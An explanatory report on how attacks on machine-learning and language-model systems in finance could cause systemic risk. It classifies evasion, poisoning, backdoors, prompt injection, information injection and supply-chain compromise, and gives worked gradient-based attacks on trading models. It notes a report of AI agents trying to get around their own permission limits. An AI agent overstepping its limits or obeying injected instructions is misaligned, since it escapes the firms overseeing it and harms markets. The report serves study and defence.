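# Cyberattacks on AI systems as a source of systemic financial risk

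## How markets and infrastructure use AI, and what makes a risk systemic

Banks, trading firms, payment operators and utilities use machine-learning models to make or shape decisions that people or fixed rules used to make. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from patterns in past data instead of following rules that somebody wrote. Firms use these models to forecast share prices, detect fraudulent card payments, set credit limits and predict how much electricity a city will need tomorrow. An attacker who can feed a model deceptive inputs, corrupt it or cut it off can therefore change what a firm does without breaking into its accounts. The attack would usually cause a loss at one firm, but researchers and regulators also ask whether such an attack could set off a market crash or stop a service that the whole economy relies on.

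### From market data to an order

In algorithmic trading, computer programs analyse the market and send the orders. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) calls it the most common form of stock trading and describes three steps that most systems share. First, the system cleans and condenses the incoming data. A prediction model, which traders call the alpha model, then estimates where the price will go. Finally, an execution unit uses that estimate to place a buy or sell order, or to hold, within the firm's risk policy.

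The data come from a broker or another outside supplier. They can include company accounts and economic reports, but more than 80% of alpha models use technical indicators, which are computed from market data such as past prices. This approach assumes that the price already reflects all other relevant information. Software bugs and mistaken orders often introduce errors into these feeds, so some systems filter out abnormal values before they reach the model.

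Nehemya and colleagues, for example, built models for their experiments that each took in 25 minutes of trading in one stock. Each minute's record gave the opening, highest, lowest and closing price, and the number of shares traded. The preparation step split the 25 minutes into five-minute blocks and computed each block's average price, how much the price varied and how steeply it was rising or falling. It expressed the change from one block to the next as log(Pᵢ / Pᵢ₋₁), where Pᵢ is the average price in block i; for small moves this is close to the percentage change. With the hour and minute added, this produced 17 numbers. A neural network, a kind of model loosely patterned on the brain, then used these numbers to predict whether the price would be higher or lower in five minutes. The three networks in the study were right between 65.6% and 68.3% of the time on data outside their training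 set. Nehemya and colleagues regard anything above 50% as enough to build a profitable strategy on, though a real trader would also have to cover trading costs.

Turning predictions into orders is often the crudest part of a trading system. When Nehemya and colleagues wrote, most systems still used fixed rules to choose orders, such as "buy if the model predicts a rise and the firm holds less than its limit". Whoever controls the prediction therefore controls much of what the system does. In high-frequency trading, a firm places large numbers of orders within fractions of a second, so nobody has time to look at an order before it goes out.

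A trading agent reads market data and news and places orders. It is built on a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, so it can take in ordinary prose as well as numbers. This means a false news story can reach it directly.

### Other uses, and how much autonomy firms allow

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the security of financial AI, lists credit scoring, fraud and money-laundering checks, and risk management alongside trading. In each of these, a score leads to an action, such as blocking a payment, approving a loan or tightening a risk limit. Often another program takes that action, so a person has little chance to step in. The results can also return to the model as new data, which makes a small error last. For instance, if a fraud model wrongly clears a certain pattern of payments, the bank's records may list those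 payments as honest, and the next version of the model will learn from those records.

In October 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms in the UK, noted that AI agents can also already manage payments and investments and deal with other agents, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Electricity grid operators must keep supply and demand in balance at every moment, and they use machine-learning forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output to help decide which plants should run.

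Data on AI use by industry outside finance are limited. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a 2025 report by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues for the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors financial stability, cites Eurostat data on non-financial companies. On average, 13% of these companies in the EU used some form of AI in 2024, up from 8% a year earlier. The share was above 25% in Denmark and Sweden and below 4% in Greece, Hungary, Poland, Bulgaria and Romania. These figures do not separate utilities from other companies.

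The most detailed recent figures for finance come from the fourth UK survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The rise is less certain than these figures suggest, because the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions both changed. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes these changes, and also that most of the detailed findings rest on the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Use is also concentrated in a few firms. The top ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported and 62% of those that matter most to the firms' business.

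Among the 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to recommend actions that people then decided on and carried out. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater also do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times.

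That 2% is a share of firms rather than decisions, and it covers only agents, which are a young technology. It leaves out older alpha models and fraud filters, whose outputs can trigger actions automatically. Báo Mới's *AI trong ngành tài chính*, a Vietnamese report on the same events, describes the big trading firms' ban as applying specifically to decisions by AI agents. A firm could forbid a language-model agent to trade and still run a program that sends orders based on a neural network's forecast. This probably explains why Zeng and colleagues describe financial AI as a primary decision engine with minimal human intervention, while hardly any British firms report giving their agents much autonomy.

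Banks elsewhere expect to go further, according to a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by the research firm FT Longitude, with the software companies SAS and Microsoft. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that all but one of the banks used AI in credit and risk decisions, and that 76% expected AI to make such decisions autonomously at scale by 2031. Yet 42% had no defined "kill switch", a means of shutting off a model that crosses a preset boundary. SAS and Microsoft sell AI products to banks, so the survey's findings, both the optimistic and the worrying ones, call for some caution.

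### When a loss becomes systemic

Systemic risk is the risk that disruption spreads until the financial system can no longer provide services the economy needs, such as payments, credit and a working market for shares and bonds. A loss can be large without being systemic. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent a flood of unintended orders to the stock market. Knight lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, and outside investors had to rescue it within days. The loss was not systemic, because other firms kept trading and banks kept lending.

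The failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008, by contrast, made it harder for companies that had never dealt with Lehman to borrow. A money-market fund, a type of fund that savers treat almost like a bank account, held Lehman's debt and could no longer repay its investors in full. Investors in other funds became worried and withdrew their money. Those funds then bought less of the short-term debt that ordinary companies use to pay suppliers and staff, and the US government stepped in to guarantee the funds.

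Cecchetti and colleagues trace systemic risk to five sources, and several of them were at work in 2008:

- Liquidity mismatch: an institution owes money at short notice but holds assets that it cannot sell quickly.
- Common exposure: many firms depend on the same thing, whether an asset, a model, a set of data or a supplier.
- Interconnectedness: when one firm fails, the firms that lent to it or traded with it run short as well.
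- Lack of substitutability: nobody else can take over a service when its provider stops.
- Leverage: firms invest borrowed money, so that a modest fall in prices can wipe out their own capital and force them to sell.

AI can make these existing risks worse. Cecchetti and colleagues rank the features of AI that could do so, with the difficulty of monitoring AI systems first, followed by the small number of suppliers and the similarity of the models that firms use. Similar models can make price falls larger. If the models at ten firms treat the same signal as a reason to sell, ten sell orders arrive together and push the price down further than any one of them would have done. The models may then treat the lower price as a reason to sell more. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, examined this possibility in November 2026.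 According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee considered what could happen when many AI agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, and the Bank warned that increasingly autonomous systems could amplify market swings.

Failures outside finance can also disrupt the financial system. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI system that runs an energy grid or a telecom network fails. This could paralyse digital payments and trading platforms, quickly turning a technical fault into a financial crisis, even without a cyberattack.

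### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and accidents

Public discussion of AI and financial stability often conflates events with different causes. An attack on an AI system is a deliberate act that makes a model, or the data, software and services around it, behave wrongly, leak information or stop working. The attacker might alter a model's input data, corrupt its training data, or hide instructions in a document that a language model will process. Zeng and colleagues observe that attackers in finance often work through legitimate channels open to anyone, such as submitting a loan application or placing an order. The weakness lies in how the model learns and makes inferences, so fixing bugs in the surrounding code may not remove it.

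An AI-enabled attack is a cyberattack in which the attacker uses AI as a tool, whatever the target. If a criminal uses a language model to find a flaw in a bank's payment software, the attack is AI-enabled even if the bank uses no AI itself. Much of the official concern in 2026 is about such attacks. In the British survey, 80% of respondents expected the cyber capabilities of the most advanced AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years, as Lewis Silkin reports. In July 2026 the Bank of England warned that such models were getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the rush to repair those flaws could itself disrupt tightly connected networks, according to Báo Mới. Cecchetti and colleagues also include "malicious uses" among eleven features of AI that add to systemic risk, by which they mean the use of AI by fraudsters, hackers and market manipulators.

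None of this is evidence that anyone could bring down a market by deceiving trading models. An attacker may use AI to work out which inputs will mislead a bank's model, but claims about attacks that use AI and claims about attacks on AI need separate evidence.

Knight Capital's loss was an accident, with no attacker involved. Researchers at the Wharton School simulated trading programs and found that they could drift into manipulating prices just by reacting to each other's moves, without communicating, 凤凰网 reports. Ron Minsky, who helps to lead technology at the trading firm Jane Street, has described a serious security problem in which AI agents try to get around the limits on their own permissions, according to Báo Mới; no outsider has to prompt them. Accidents are useful evidence of how far damage spreads once a program misbehaves, but they cannot show that an attacker could cause the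 same misbehaviour deliberately and at a chosen time.

Still, the defences against faults and sabotage overlap, because a bank needs an alternative supplier whichever one causes an outage. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report that the Bank cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason for financial institutions to avoid relying on a single provider of critical software.

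### Five conditions for a systemic attack

A deceived model is a long way from a financial crisis. For an attack on an AI system to become systemic, five conditions have to hold together:

1. The attacker changes a model's output. The output may be a forecast, a score or an instruction, and the change may consist in the model giving no output at all.
2. The output becomes an action before anyone checks it. The action may be a sell order, a blocked payment or a command to a power plant. A check may come from a person or from a separate program.
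3. The attack pushes many firms the same way. They may run the same model, buy the same data or react alike to the same false news. They may also depend on one piece of financial market infrastructure, the shared systems that pay, clear, settle and record transactions.
4. The firms' actions are large enough to move the market or stop a service. In a market this depends on price impact, which is how far an order moves the price of what the firm is trading. In a payment system or a power grid it depends on how much capacity fails and whether anything can replace it.
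5. Trading halts, people and recovery plans fail to contain the damage. Many exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too far too fast, and firms keep staff and backup systems for emergencies. Prices can also recover by themselves, as US share prices largely did within the hour in the "flash crash" of May 2010.

Because every condition is necessary, the probability that an attempted attack becomes systemic is a product:

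P(systemic) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Here p₁ is the probability that the first condition holds, and each later term is the probability that its condition holds given that all the earlier ones do. If every term were one half, the product would be about 3%. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate, but it shows why a high success rate for attacks on a single model is weak evidence of danger to a market.

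The qualification "given that all the earlier ones do" matters because the conditions are linked. If many firms rent one supplier's model, an attacker who changes its output has already done most of what is needed to push them all in the same direction. Speed links two other conditions, because a system that acts too fast for anyone to check its orders also leaves less time to stop the damage. Estimating the five probabilities separately and multiplying them as though the conditions were independent could therefore make a systemic attack look much less likely than it is.

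## The kinds of attack on machine-learning systems

An attacker has to change what a model produces before the attack can spread from one firm to others, and there are many ways to do that. They differ in what the attacker needs, what goes wrong and which defence helps, so a warning about "attacks on AI" is of little use unless it specifies the kind of attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government standards body, publishes a voluntary scheme for classifying attacks. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, covers those that exploit the way models learn from data. It excludes ordinary faults such as inaccuracy, and treats break-ins to the computers that run a model as a matter for traditional cybersecurity.

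### Goal, access, knowledge and timing

Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive AI, which produces a label or a number such as a fraud score, from generative AI, which produces text or images. They then describe an attack by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which it happens. There are four possible goals:

- Integrity: the attacker makes the model produce outputs that serve the attacker, such as a low fraud score for a stolen card.
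- Availability: the attacker stops other people from getting timely and reliable service from the model.
- Confidentiality: the attacker learns something secret about the model or its data. Vassilev and colleagues call this goal "privacy", as most researchers in the field do.
- Misuse: the attacker gets round restrictions that the owner placed on a model, for instance to make a bank's chatbot draft a scam letter. This goal applies only to generative AI.

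Attackers differ in what they can access. Some control part of the training data, the model's source code or its parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Others control the inputs to a trained model, or the documents and web pages that a language model will read. Those with the least access can only send queries and see the answers. In finance, outsiders get some of this access by design, because an order from anyone with a brokerage account appears in the data that other firms' models use.

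A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, and a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about them. Researchers also study cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's design but not its parameters. White-box experiments test the worst case, so their success rates do not predict what an outsider would achieve. Even so, keeping a model's internals secret is a weak defence. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can prepare on a substitute model because adversarial examples made for one model tend to deceive others, a property called transferability.

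An attack can happen during a model's training or after its deployment. The two periods overlap for a model that keeps learning from new data.

### Deceiving a model and corrupting it

In an evasion attack, the attacker slightly changes an input so that a model already in use gives a wrong output. The changed input is called an adversarial example. A fraudster might vary the amounts and timing of a series of card payments so that the bank's fraud model scores them as normal. Real attackers often succeed without advanced mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

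Poisoning corrupts training data or model updates so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. It changes the model itself, unlike evasion, which leaves the model unchanged and doesn't affect how it treats the next customer. If someone with access to a lender's records marks unpaid loans as repaid, a credit model trained on those records will approve similar borrowers until the lender notices and retrains it.

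An attacker can also poison a model by corrupting the updates used to train it instead of the training data. In federated learning, several banks can train a shared fraud model without exchanging customer records. Each bank trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting updates to a central server. A dishonest participant can send a corrupted update, and the server cannot inspect the records behind it.

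The attacker's goal also affects how easy poisoning is to detect. Poisoning that degrades the whole model is called an availability attack, and routine accuracy checks usually reveal it. Targeted poisoning changes the outcome for a few chosen cases, so average accuracy barely changes, and Vassilev and colleagues call it notoriously hard to defend against. They also note that poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases they list involve systems that kept learning from data outsiders sent them. For example, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter in their favour.

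A backdoor is a hidden rule planted in a model that takes effect only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. A credit model with a backdoor might assess applicants normally but approve any form that contains one unusual combination of entries. Targeted poisoning fixes the affected cases in advance, whereas a backdoor lets the attacker decide later which input will carry the trigger and when to send it. An attacker could therefore wait for a market panic. Backdoors require more access than targeted poisoning, because the attacker usually has to influence both the training and the later inputs.

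### Copying a model and exposing its data

Model extraction means learning enough about a model, usually by sending it queries, to build a copy. A rival lender could send many invented applications to a bank's online credit-scoring service and train its own model on the replies. Vassilev and colleagues cite proofs that an exact copy is impossible and that even a copy with the same behaviour can take too much computation to build. But attackers often extract a model to prepare for evasion, and a rough copy may be enough for that. Zeng and colleagues review an experiment in which attacks built on imperfect imitations of automated trading programs also worked on the originals.

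A privacy attack tries to extract information about the people or firms in a model's training data. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in that data. If a lender trained a model only on customers who had fallen behind on their payments, finding a person's record in the data would reveal that they had fallen behind. In property inference, the attacker learns something about the data as a whole, such as the share of a bank's borrowers who are in arrears.

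Vassilev and colleagues group model extraction with privacy attacks because both expose secrets, but a defence against one may not stop the other. Differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise during training, limits what anyone can learn about a single record but offers no guarantee against someone copying the model. In a privacy attack, unlike an ordinary data breach, the attacker can infer a database's contents from the model's answers without entering the database.

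### Instructions, false evidence and compromised suppliers

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Prompt injection exploits this by inserting text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The attacker can type the text to the model as a user (direct injection) or plant it in something the model will later retrieve (indirect injection). For example, a company could hide a sentence in its annual report that instructs banks' AI research assistants to recommend its shares.

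In information injection, an attacker plants false but ordinary-looking information that an AI agent accepts as evidence and acts on. For example, a web page made to look like a news site might falsely report that a manufacturer has lost its largest customer. A trading agent that reads the page and sells the manufacturer's shares is doing what its operator asked. Information injection looks like prompt injection because both arrive as text, but they need different defences. A filter that removed every instruction from incoming documents would stop prompt injection but not the false report, so the agent would have to check the claim against other sources. The NIST index of attacks has no separate entry for information injection.

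Supply-chain compromise means tampering with something a firm obtains from outside, such as a pre-trained model, a dataset or a software component. If an attacker altered a fraud model at the company that sells it, every bank that installed the new version would receive the altered copy. Supply-chain compromise is a route of attack, and attackers frequently use it to poison models, which is why people often confuse the two. Either can occur alone, since a bank's own employee can poison a model without involving a supplier, and a supplier's software can carry ordinary malicious code unrelated to machine learning. Further training on a bank's own data may not clean a purchased model, since Vassilev and colleagues report that some backdoors survive such training.

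### A taxonomy built for finance

NIST's scheme is meant for every industry. Zeng and colleagues start from the way financial firms run their models, and sort attacks into seventeen subtypes over three stages:

- Training and updating has six subtypes. Three poison the data, through labels, individual values or whole records. Three poison the model, through entire updates, a few selected parameters or a hidden trigger.
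- Deployment and inference, when a finished model produces outputs, has four. The attacker may edit chosen inputs, calculate a change in one step, refine it over many steps, or prepare it on another model.
- Operation and monitoring has seven. Four are prompt injections, which work through single characters, words, whole instructions or outside documents. Three involve deepfakes, which are faces, voices or videos that AI has generated or altered. These may invent a person, put one person's face on another, or defeat software that looks for fakes.

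Knowing what an attacker in finance can realistically do is more useful than a list of labels for attacks. In many experiments on images, the attacker may change any part of a picture as long as the total change is small. In one experiment on high-frequency trading that Zeng and colleagues review, the attacker could not edit prices directly and could only add orders, in whole numbers of shares and within a fixed amount of capital. Rounding to whole shares weakened the attack on some stocks. Attackers can also be short of time. For example, a thief with a stolen card has to find a pattern of payments that works before the bank blocks the card.

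Company accounts impose a different limit. A balance sheet has to satisfy the identity

assets = liabilities + equity

so nobody can alter one figure and leave the rest alone. A company that reports €10 million of sales that never took place also has to show €10 million in cash or unpaid invoices, and, ignoring costs and tax, its equity rises by the same amount. Next year's accounts then have to explain what became of the invoices. Zeng and colleagues describe a simulated attack on models that assess financial reports, in which the altered figures had to remain consistent within each year and between years. It aimed to raise reported earnings per share and lower a standard fraud score at the same time, and did both in about half of the attempts. The simulated attacker had access to the model's internal calculations, however, and the study did not test whether an independent audit would have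 caught the changes.

Continuous retraining helps attackers because each update is another chance to add bad records, and small shifts can build up. Zeng and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data in which such an attack raised the model's error rate to only 0.73% by the tenth round of updates, but to 30% by the fifteenth. A bank that monitored only its average accuracy could get very little warning.

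The seventeen subtypes overlap because "input manipulation" describes what the attacker changes, while "single-step" and "optimisation-based" describe how the attacker calculates the change. The attack on company accounts, for example, appears under input manipulation but also uses optimisation. Zeng and colleagues also have no subtype for model extraction, membership inference, supplier compromise or attacks that overload a model with demanding queries. They deliberately put privacy outside their main scope, but the lack of a subtype for supplier compromise is a serious omission for anyone interested in systemic risk.

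Much of the evidence Zeng and colleagues use also comes from outside finance. They connect one backdoor attack with fraud screening shared by several banks, but the attack was tested on photographs of everyday scenes, and it places its triggers along the edges of shapes, which a table of payments does not have. Claims that a technique "transfers" to finance are therefore often hypotheses. The "systemic risk priority" they assign to many of the subtypes also calls for caution. For poisoning, the rating depends mainly on how few resources an attack needs, how well hidden it is and how long it lasts. Those qualities help to show how badly one firm or one group of cooperating banks could suffer, but they are not evidence that firms across the market would act in the same way.

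### Cases that fit more than one class

A headline can be used for different kinds of attack. An invented story written in normal prose is information injection. A true headline in which someone has replaced some letters with look-alikes, so that a person reads it correctly but a program does not, is evasion. A headline containing hidden instructions to a language model is prompt injection. Zeng and colleagues classify the use of look-alike letters as prompt injection, even though such a headline need not contain instructions. The label matters because restoring the original letters would repair the altered headline but would not help against an invented story. A false story can cause harm when an agent acts on it, and again if a firm later uses it as training data.

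Vassilev and colleagues classify a deepfake that passes an identity check as evasion. Their main example is ID.me, a service that American state agencies used to verify people who claimed unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020 it recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or other people's pictures. Zeng and colleagues put deepfakes in a separate class within the operation stage, although the deception happens when a model assesses an input, as in other evasion attacks.

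An attack on an AI system has AI as its target, while an AI-enabled attack uses AI as a tool. A deepfake that deceives face-recognition software is both. If the same video deceives an employee on a call, and no model is involved in the decision, it is only an AI-enabled attack. An AI system can also be attacked without AI. For example, US prosecutors alleged in 2022 that a man in New Jersey had used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

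An outage at a model supplier can happen without anyone deceiving a model. An engineer's mistake could take the service down by accident. An attacker could cause the same outage by breaking into the supplier's computers, which Vassilev and colleagues would leave to traditional cybersecurity, or by sending queries chosen to consume as much computing power as possible, which they include as an "energy-latency" attack. Both deliberate acts count under the broader definition of an attack on an AI system, which covers the services around a model.

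### Market manipulation or cyberattack?

The hardest case is a real trade placed to mislead a model. A trader might place large buy orders because other firms' models will treat them as a sign of rising demand. The models forecast a higher price, their firms buy, and the trader sells to them. The data feed is accurate, and the trader has not accessed any computer without permission. Under NIST's scheme this still looks like evasion, because the attacker has shaped an input to get the output they want from a model in use, and the definition does not require unauthorised access. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical kind because they can use a system's normal interfaces.

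Financial law has dealt with similar conduct for years without mentioning machine learning. In American futures markets, spoofing is illegal, which means that traders may not place an order intending to cancel it before anyone trades against it. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders that give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. Computer-crime laws, by contrast, usually apply only when someone gains access without permission. A trader who misleads a model with real orders might therefore count as an attacker in the research literature and be guilty of market manipulation without having committed a computer crime.

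It can be unclear whether a trader is manipulating the market, because any large order moves the price and the trader may simply want the shares. In 2010 a court in Oslo convicted two Norwegian day traders who had profited by working out how an American broker's trading program changed its prices after each trade. Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012. Their trades were real, and anyone could have discovered the weakness in the program's predictable reactions by watching the market.

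How an attacker misleads a model also affects which law applies. Someone who breaks into a data supplier and alters a price has committed a computer crime. Someone who publishes an invented story about a company may have committed market manipulation or fraud. Someone who trades to create a misleading signal may have broken the law, depending largely on intent. All three could push the same model towards the same wrong forecast, but they would leave different traces. A bank's security team looks for intruders, while an exchange's surveillance staff look for suspicious orders, and neither may know that a model was the target.

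It is therefore better to decide separately whether someone meant to make a model behave wrongly and whether the method was unlawful. Treating every such trade as a cyberattack would include some legal trading strategies, while counting only break-ins would miss attacks carried out through the market.

Neither Vassilev and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues estimate how many firms a single attack would reach, so the last column of this table is a judgement based on how each attack works.

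| Class | What the attacker must control | Damage | Could it plausibly affect many firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Inputs to a model in use | Integrity | Yes, if firms read the same market data and their models make similar errors; less likely for loan applications or card payments, which usually go to one firm |
| Poisoning | Part of the training data, or updates to a model | Integrity or availability | Yes, if firms share the data or the model; otherwise the damage starts at one firm |
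| Backdoor | The training process or the model, and later inputs that carry the trigger | Integrity | Yes, if many firms use the model and the trigger can reach them together |
| Model extraction | Queries to the model | Confidentiality | Not directly, though a copy can help an attacker prepare evasion |
| Privacy attack | Queries to the model, or access to its parameters | Confidentiality | Unlikely, since the harm falls mainly on one firm and the people in its data |
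| Prompt injection | Text that a language model reads | Integrity, availability, confidentiality or misuse | Yes, if many firms' agents read the same document and can act on it |
| Information injection | A source that agents treat as evidence | Integrity of the agents' decisions | Yes, if the false report spreads widely before anyone corrects it |
| Supply-chain compromise | A model, data set or component at a supplier | Any of the four goals | Yes, because one altered product can reach every customer |
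| Overload or deliberate outage | Demanding queries, or the supplier's computers | Availability | Yes, if many firms depend on the service and have no substitute |

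## Small changes to market data that mislead trading models

An evasion attack can change a trading model's forecast from a fall to a rise by altering market data in ways that look like ordinary noise. This can work even on a model that tolerates ordinary noise, as any useful model must, because noise pushes the model's inputs in random directions, while an attacker can push each input in the direction that moves the forecast toward a rise.

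### Why a small change can flip a prediction

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a model has five inputs, such as recent price changes, and predicts a rise when the score is above zero and a fall when it is below. The attacker wants it to predict a rise. Raising an input with a positive weight increases the score, and so does lowering an input with a negative weight. The attacker therefore adds 0.05 to the inputs with positive weights and subtracts 0.05 from the others:

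| Input | Weight | Original value | Weight × value | Altered value | Weight × altered value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.25 | 0.200 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.40 | −0.200 | 0.35 | −0.175 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.10 | −0.030 | −0.05 | −0.015 |
| 4 | −0.9 | 0.10 | −0.090 | 0.05 | −0.045 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Score | | | −0.110 | | 0.040 |

No input has moved by more than 0.05, but the score has moved by 0.15 and the model now predicts a rise. In general, if the attacker shifts every input by an amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score moves by

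ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

which in this example is 0.05 × 3.0 = 0.15. Simply raising all five inputs by 0.05 would have moved the score by only 0.01, because the positive and negative weights nearly cancel out.

The attacker's advantage over noise grows with the number of inputs. If a model has n inputs and all the weights have the same size w, an attacker who shifts each input by ε can move the score by nεw. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, so they typically move it by about √n × εw. With 100 inputs, the attacker moves the score about ten times as far as noise does.

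A neural network has no single weight for each input, but over a small enough range it behaves almost like a linear model. The attacker can calculate its gradient, which measures how much the model's error would change if each input rose slightly, and use this in place of the weights. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, give the standard one-step formula:

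δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL)

Here δ is the change to the inputs, L is the model's error, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of that error. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one, since it changes as the inputs change. An attacker who wants a particular forecast, rather than just a wrong one, uses the same method to move the output toward it.

### Why an attack on one model can work on another

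Calculating a gradient directly requires white-box access, so outsiders often rely on a substitute model and transferability. The linear example shows why this can work. Suppose a second firm's model uses the same five inputs with weights of 0.6, −0.7, 0.1, −0.4 and −0.2. The attacker has never seen this model and simply applies the shifts from the table. Four of the five weights have the same sign as before, so the score rises by

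0.05 × (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.2) = 0.08

With full knowledge of the second model, the attacker could have raised it by 0.10.

Two firms can end up with similar model weights without copying each other. If both train models on the same public price history to predict the same thing, the models will tend to learn the same patterns. The firms may also compute the same technical indicators, so a distorted price would enter both models in the same form. An attack built for one model should transfer less well to the other if the firms use private data or forecast over different periods.

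Researchers have found that attacks can transfer between models of many kinds of time series (measurements ordered by time). Su and colleagues cite an experiment in which attacks transferred between three types of neural network, and *INTARG* (2026), a paper on attacking forecasts in real time, cites similar findings for models that classify time series. It is much less certain how well attacks would transfer between trading firms' private models, because researchers rarely have access to those models.

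### Altering the data feed

Nehemya and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker controls the prices that reach a trading program. The attacker might intercept data on its way to one trader, run a dishonest brokerage, or break into an honest broker's systems. In the last two cases, every trader who takes data from that broker could receive the altered prices.

Prices may move before an attacker has worked out how to alter them. Nehemya and colleagues therefore looked for one pattern of small changes that would work when added to any 25 minutes of data. They calculated it in advance from 120 samples from three trading days in early January 2018.

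They used minute-by-minute prices of stocks in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from September 2017 to February 2018. They trained three types of neural network on the data up to 1 January: a plain deep network, a convolutional network, which detects short patterns, and a recurrent network, which processes data in sequence. They calculated the attack from one set of days and tested it on the following six weeks. For each stock and week, they drew 100 samples in which the price went on to rise and 100 in which it went on to fall.

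The attack was meant to make every model predict a rise. It changed prices by about 0.02% on average, or 3.6 cents for a group of shares averaging $141. With these changes, the models predicted a rise in 93.9% of cases for shares priced at $100–200, 89.6% for those at $400–650 and 91.4% for those above $900. Random changes of the same size altered that rate by no more than 2%.

The models would have predicted a rise in roughly half of the cases without the attack, so at a rate of 90%, the attack changed only about 40–44% of the predictions. Random noise changed 16–18% of them, but in both directions, so it had little effect on the share of predicted rises.

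A distortion of 0.02% in a share's price is tiny compared with the price, but it may be a fifth of the five-minute movement that a trading model is measuring. A share that typically moves 1% in a day moves about 0.1% in five minutes, because an American trading day has 78 five-minute periods and random moves grow with the square root of time.

Nehemya and colleagues then tested the pattern they had made for each network on the other two, using IBM and Apple shares. The patterns produced the chosen prediction in 93.2–95.0% of cases, about as often as on the original networks. The researchers attribute this to a weakness the three models shared because they used some of the same preprocessing code. The models had also learned from the same data. These conditions are close to the best case for an attack to transfer between models, so the result is poor evidence about rival firms that write their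 own software. It is better evidence about traders who download the same open-source program, the danger that Nehemya and colleagues emphasise.

The attack became less effective over the six weeks and was least effective in the week of 2–8 February 2018, when share prices fell sharply. Nehemya and colleagues suggest that the falling prices in the data made it harder to force predictions of a rise. They did not test an attack that forced predictions of a fall, which would be more relevant to a crash. They also measured predictions rather than trades, so the results do not show how much money anyone would have made or how far prices would have moved.

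Su and colleagues identify another practical difficulty in many attacks on forecasts. A forecasting system moves its window forward as new data arrive, so the same price appears in several windows. Once the system has recorded that price, the attacker can't change it again to suit the next window. Many published attacks calculate a separate set of changes for each window, which would require one past price to have several values at once. The reusable pattern of Nehemya and colleagues appears to have this problem too, because it assigns a change to each position in the 25-minute window, and any given minute moves from one position to the next.

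Su and colleagues designed an attack that makes only one change to each moment's data, yet it substantially reduced the accuracy of four recent forecasting models on three standard datasets. This limit makes an attack harder but still possible, so success rates from experiments without it are probably too high.

### Placing real orders

An attacker who can't reach the data feed can still trade. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, studied an attacker who changes the data only by placing orders. Their models used the order book, an exchange's list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. At each moment they took the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices and calculated

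average = Σ(price × number of shares) / Σ(number of shares)

A new order changes this average even if nobody trades against it.

Goldblum and colleagues trained a linear model, a plain neural network and a recurrent network for each of three stocks (Ford, General Electric and Nvidia). Each model received 6,000 of these averages, one every hundredth of a second for 60 seconds, and predicted whether the average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The models were right 34.2–37.1% of the time, barely better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. The researchers point out that profitable models often beat simple baselines by only a few percentage points, but they built their own models as a testbed, not to compete with those trading firms use.

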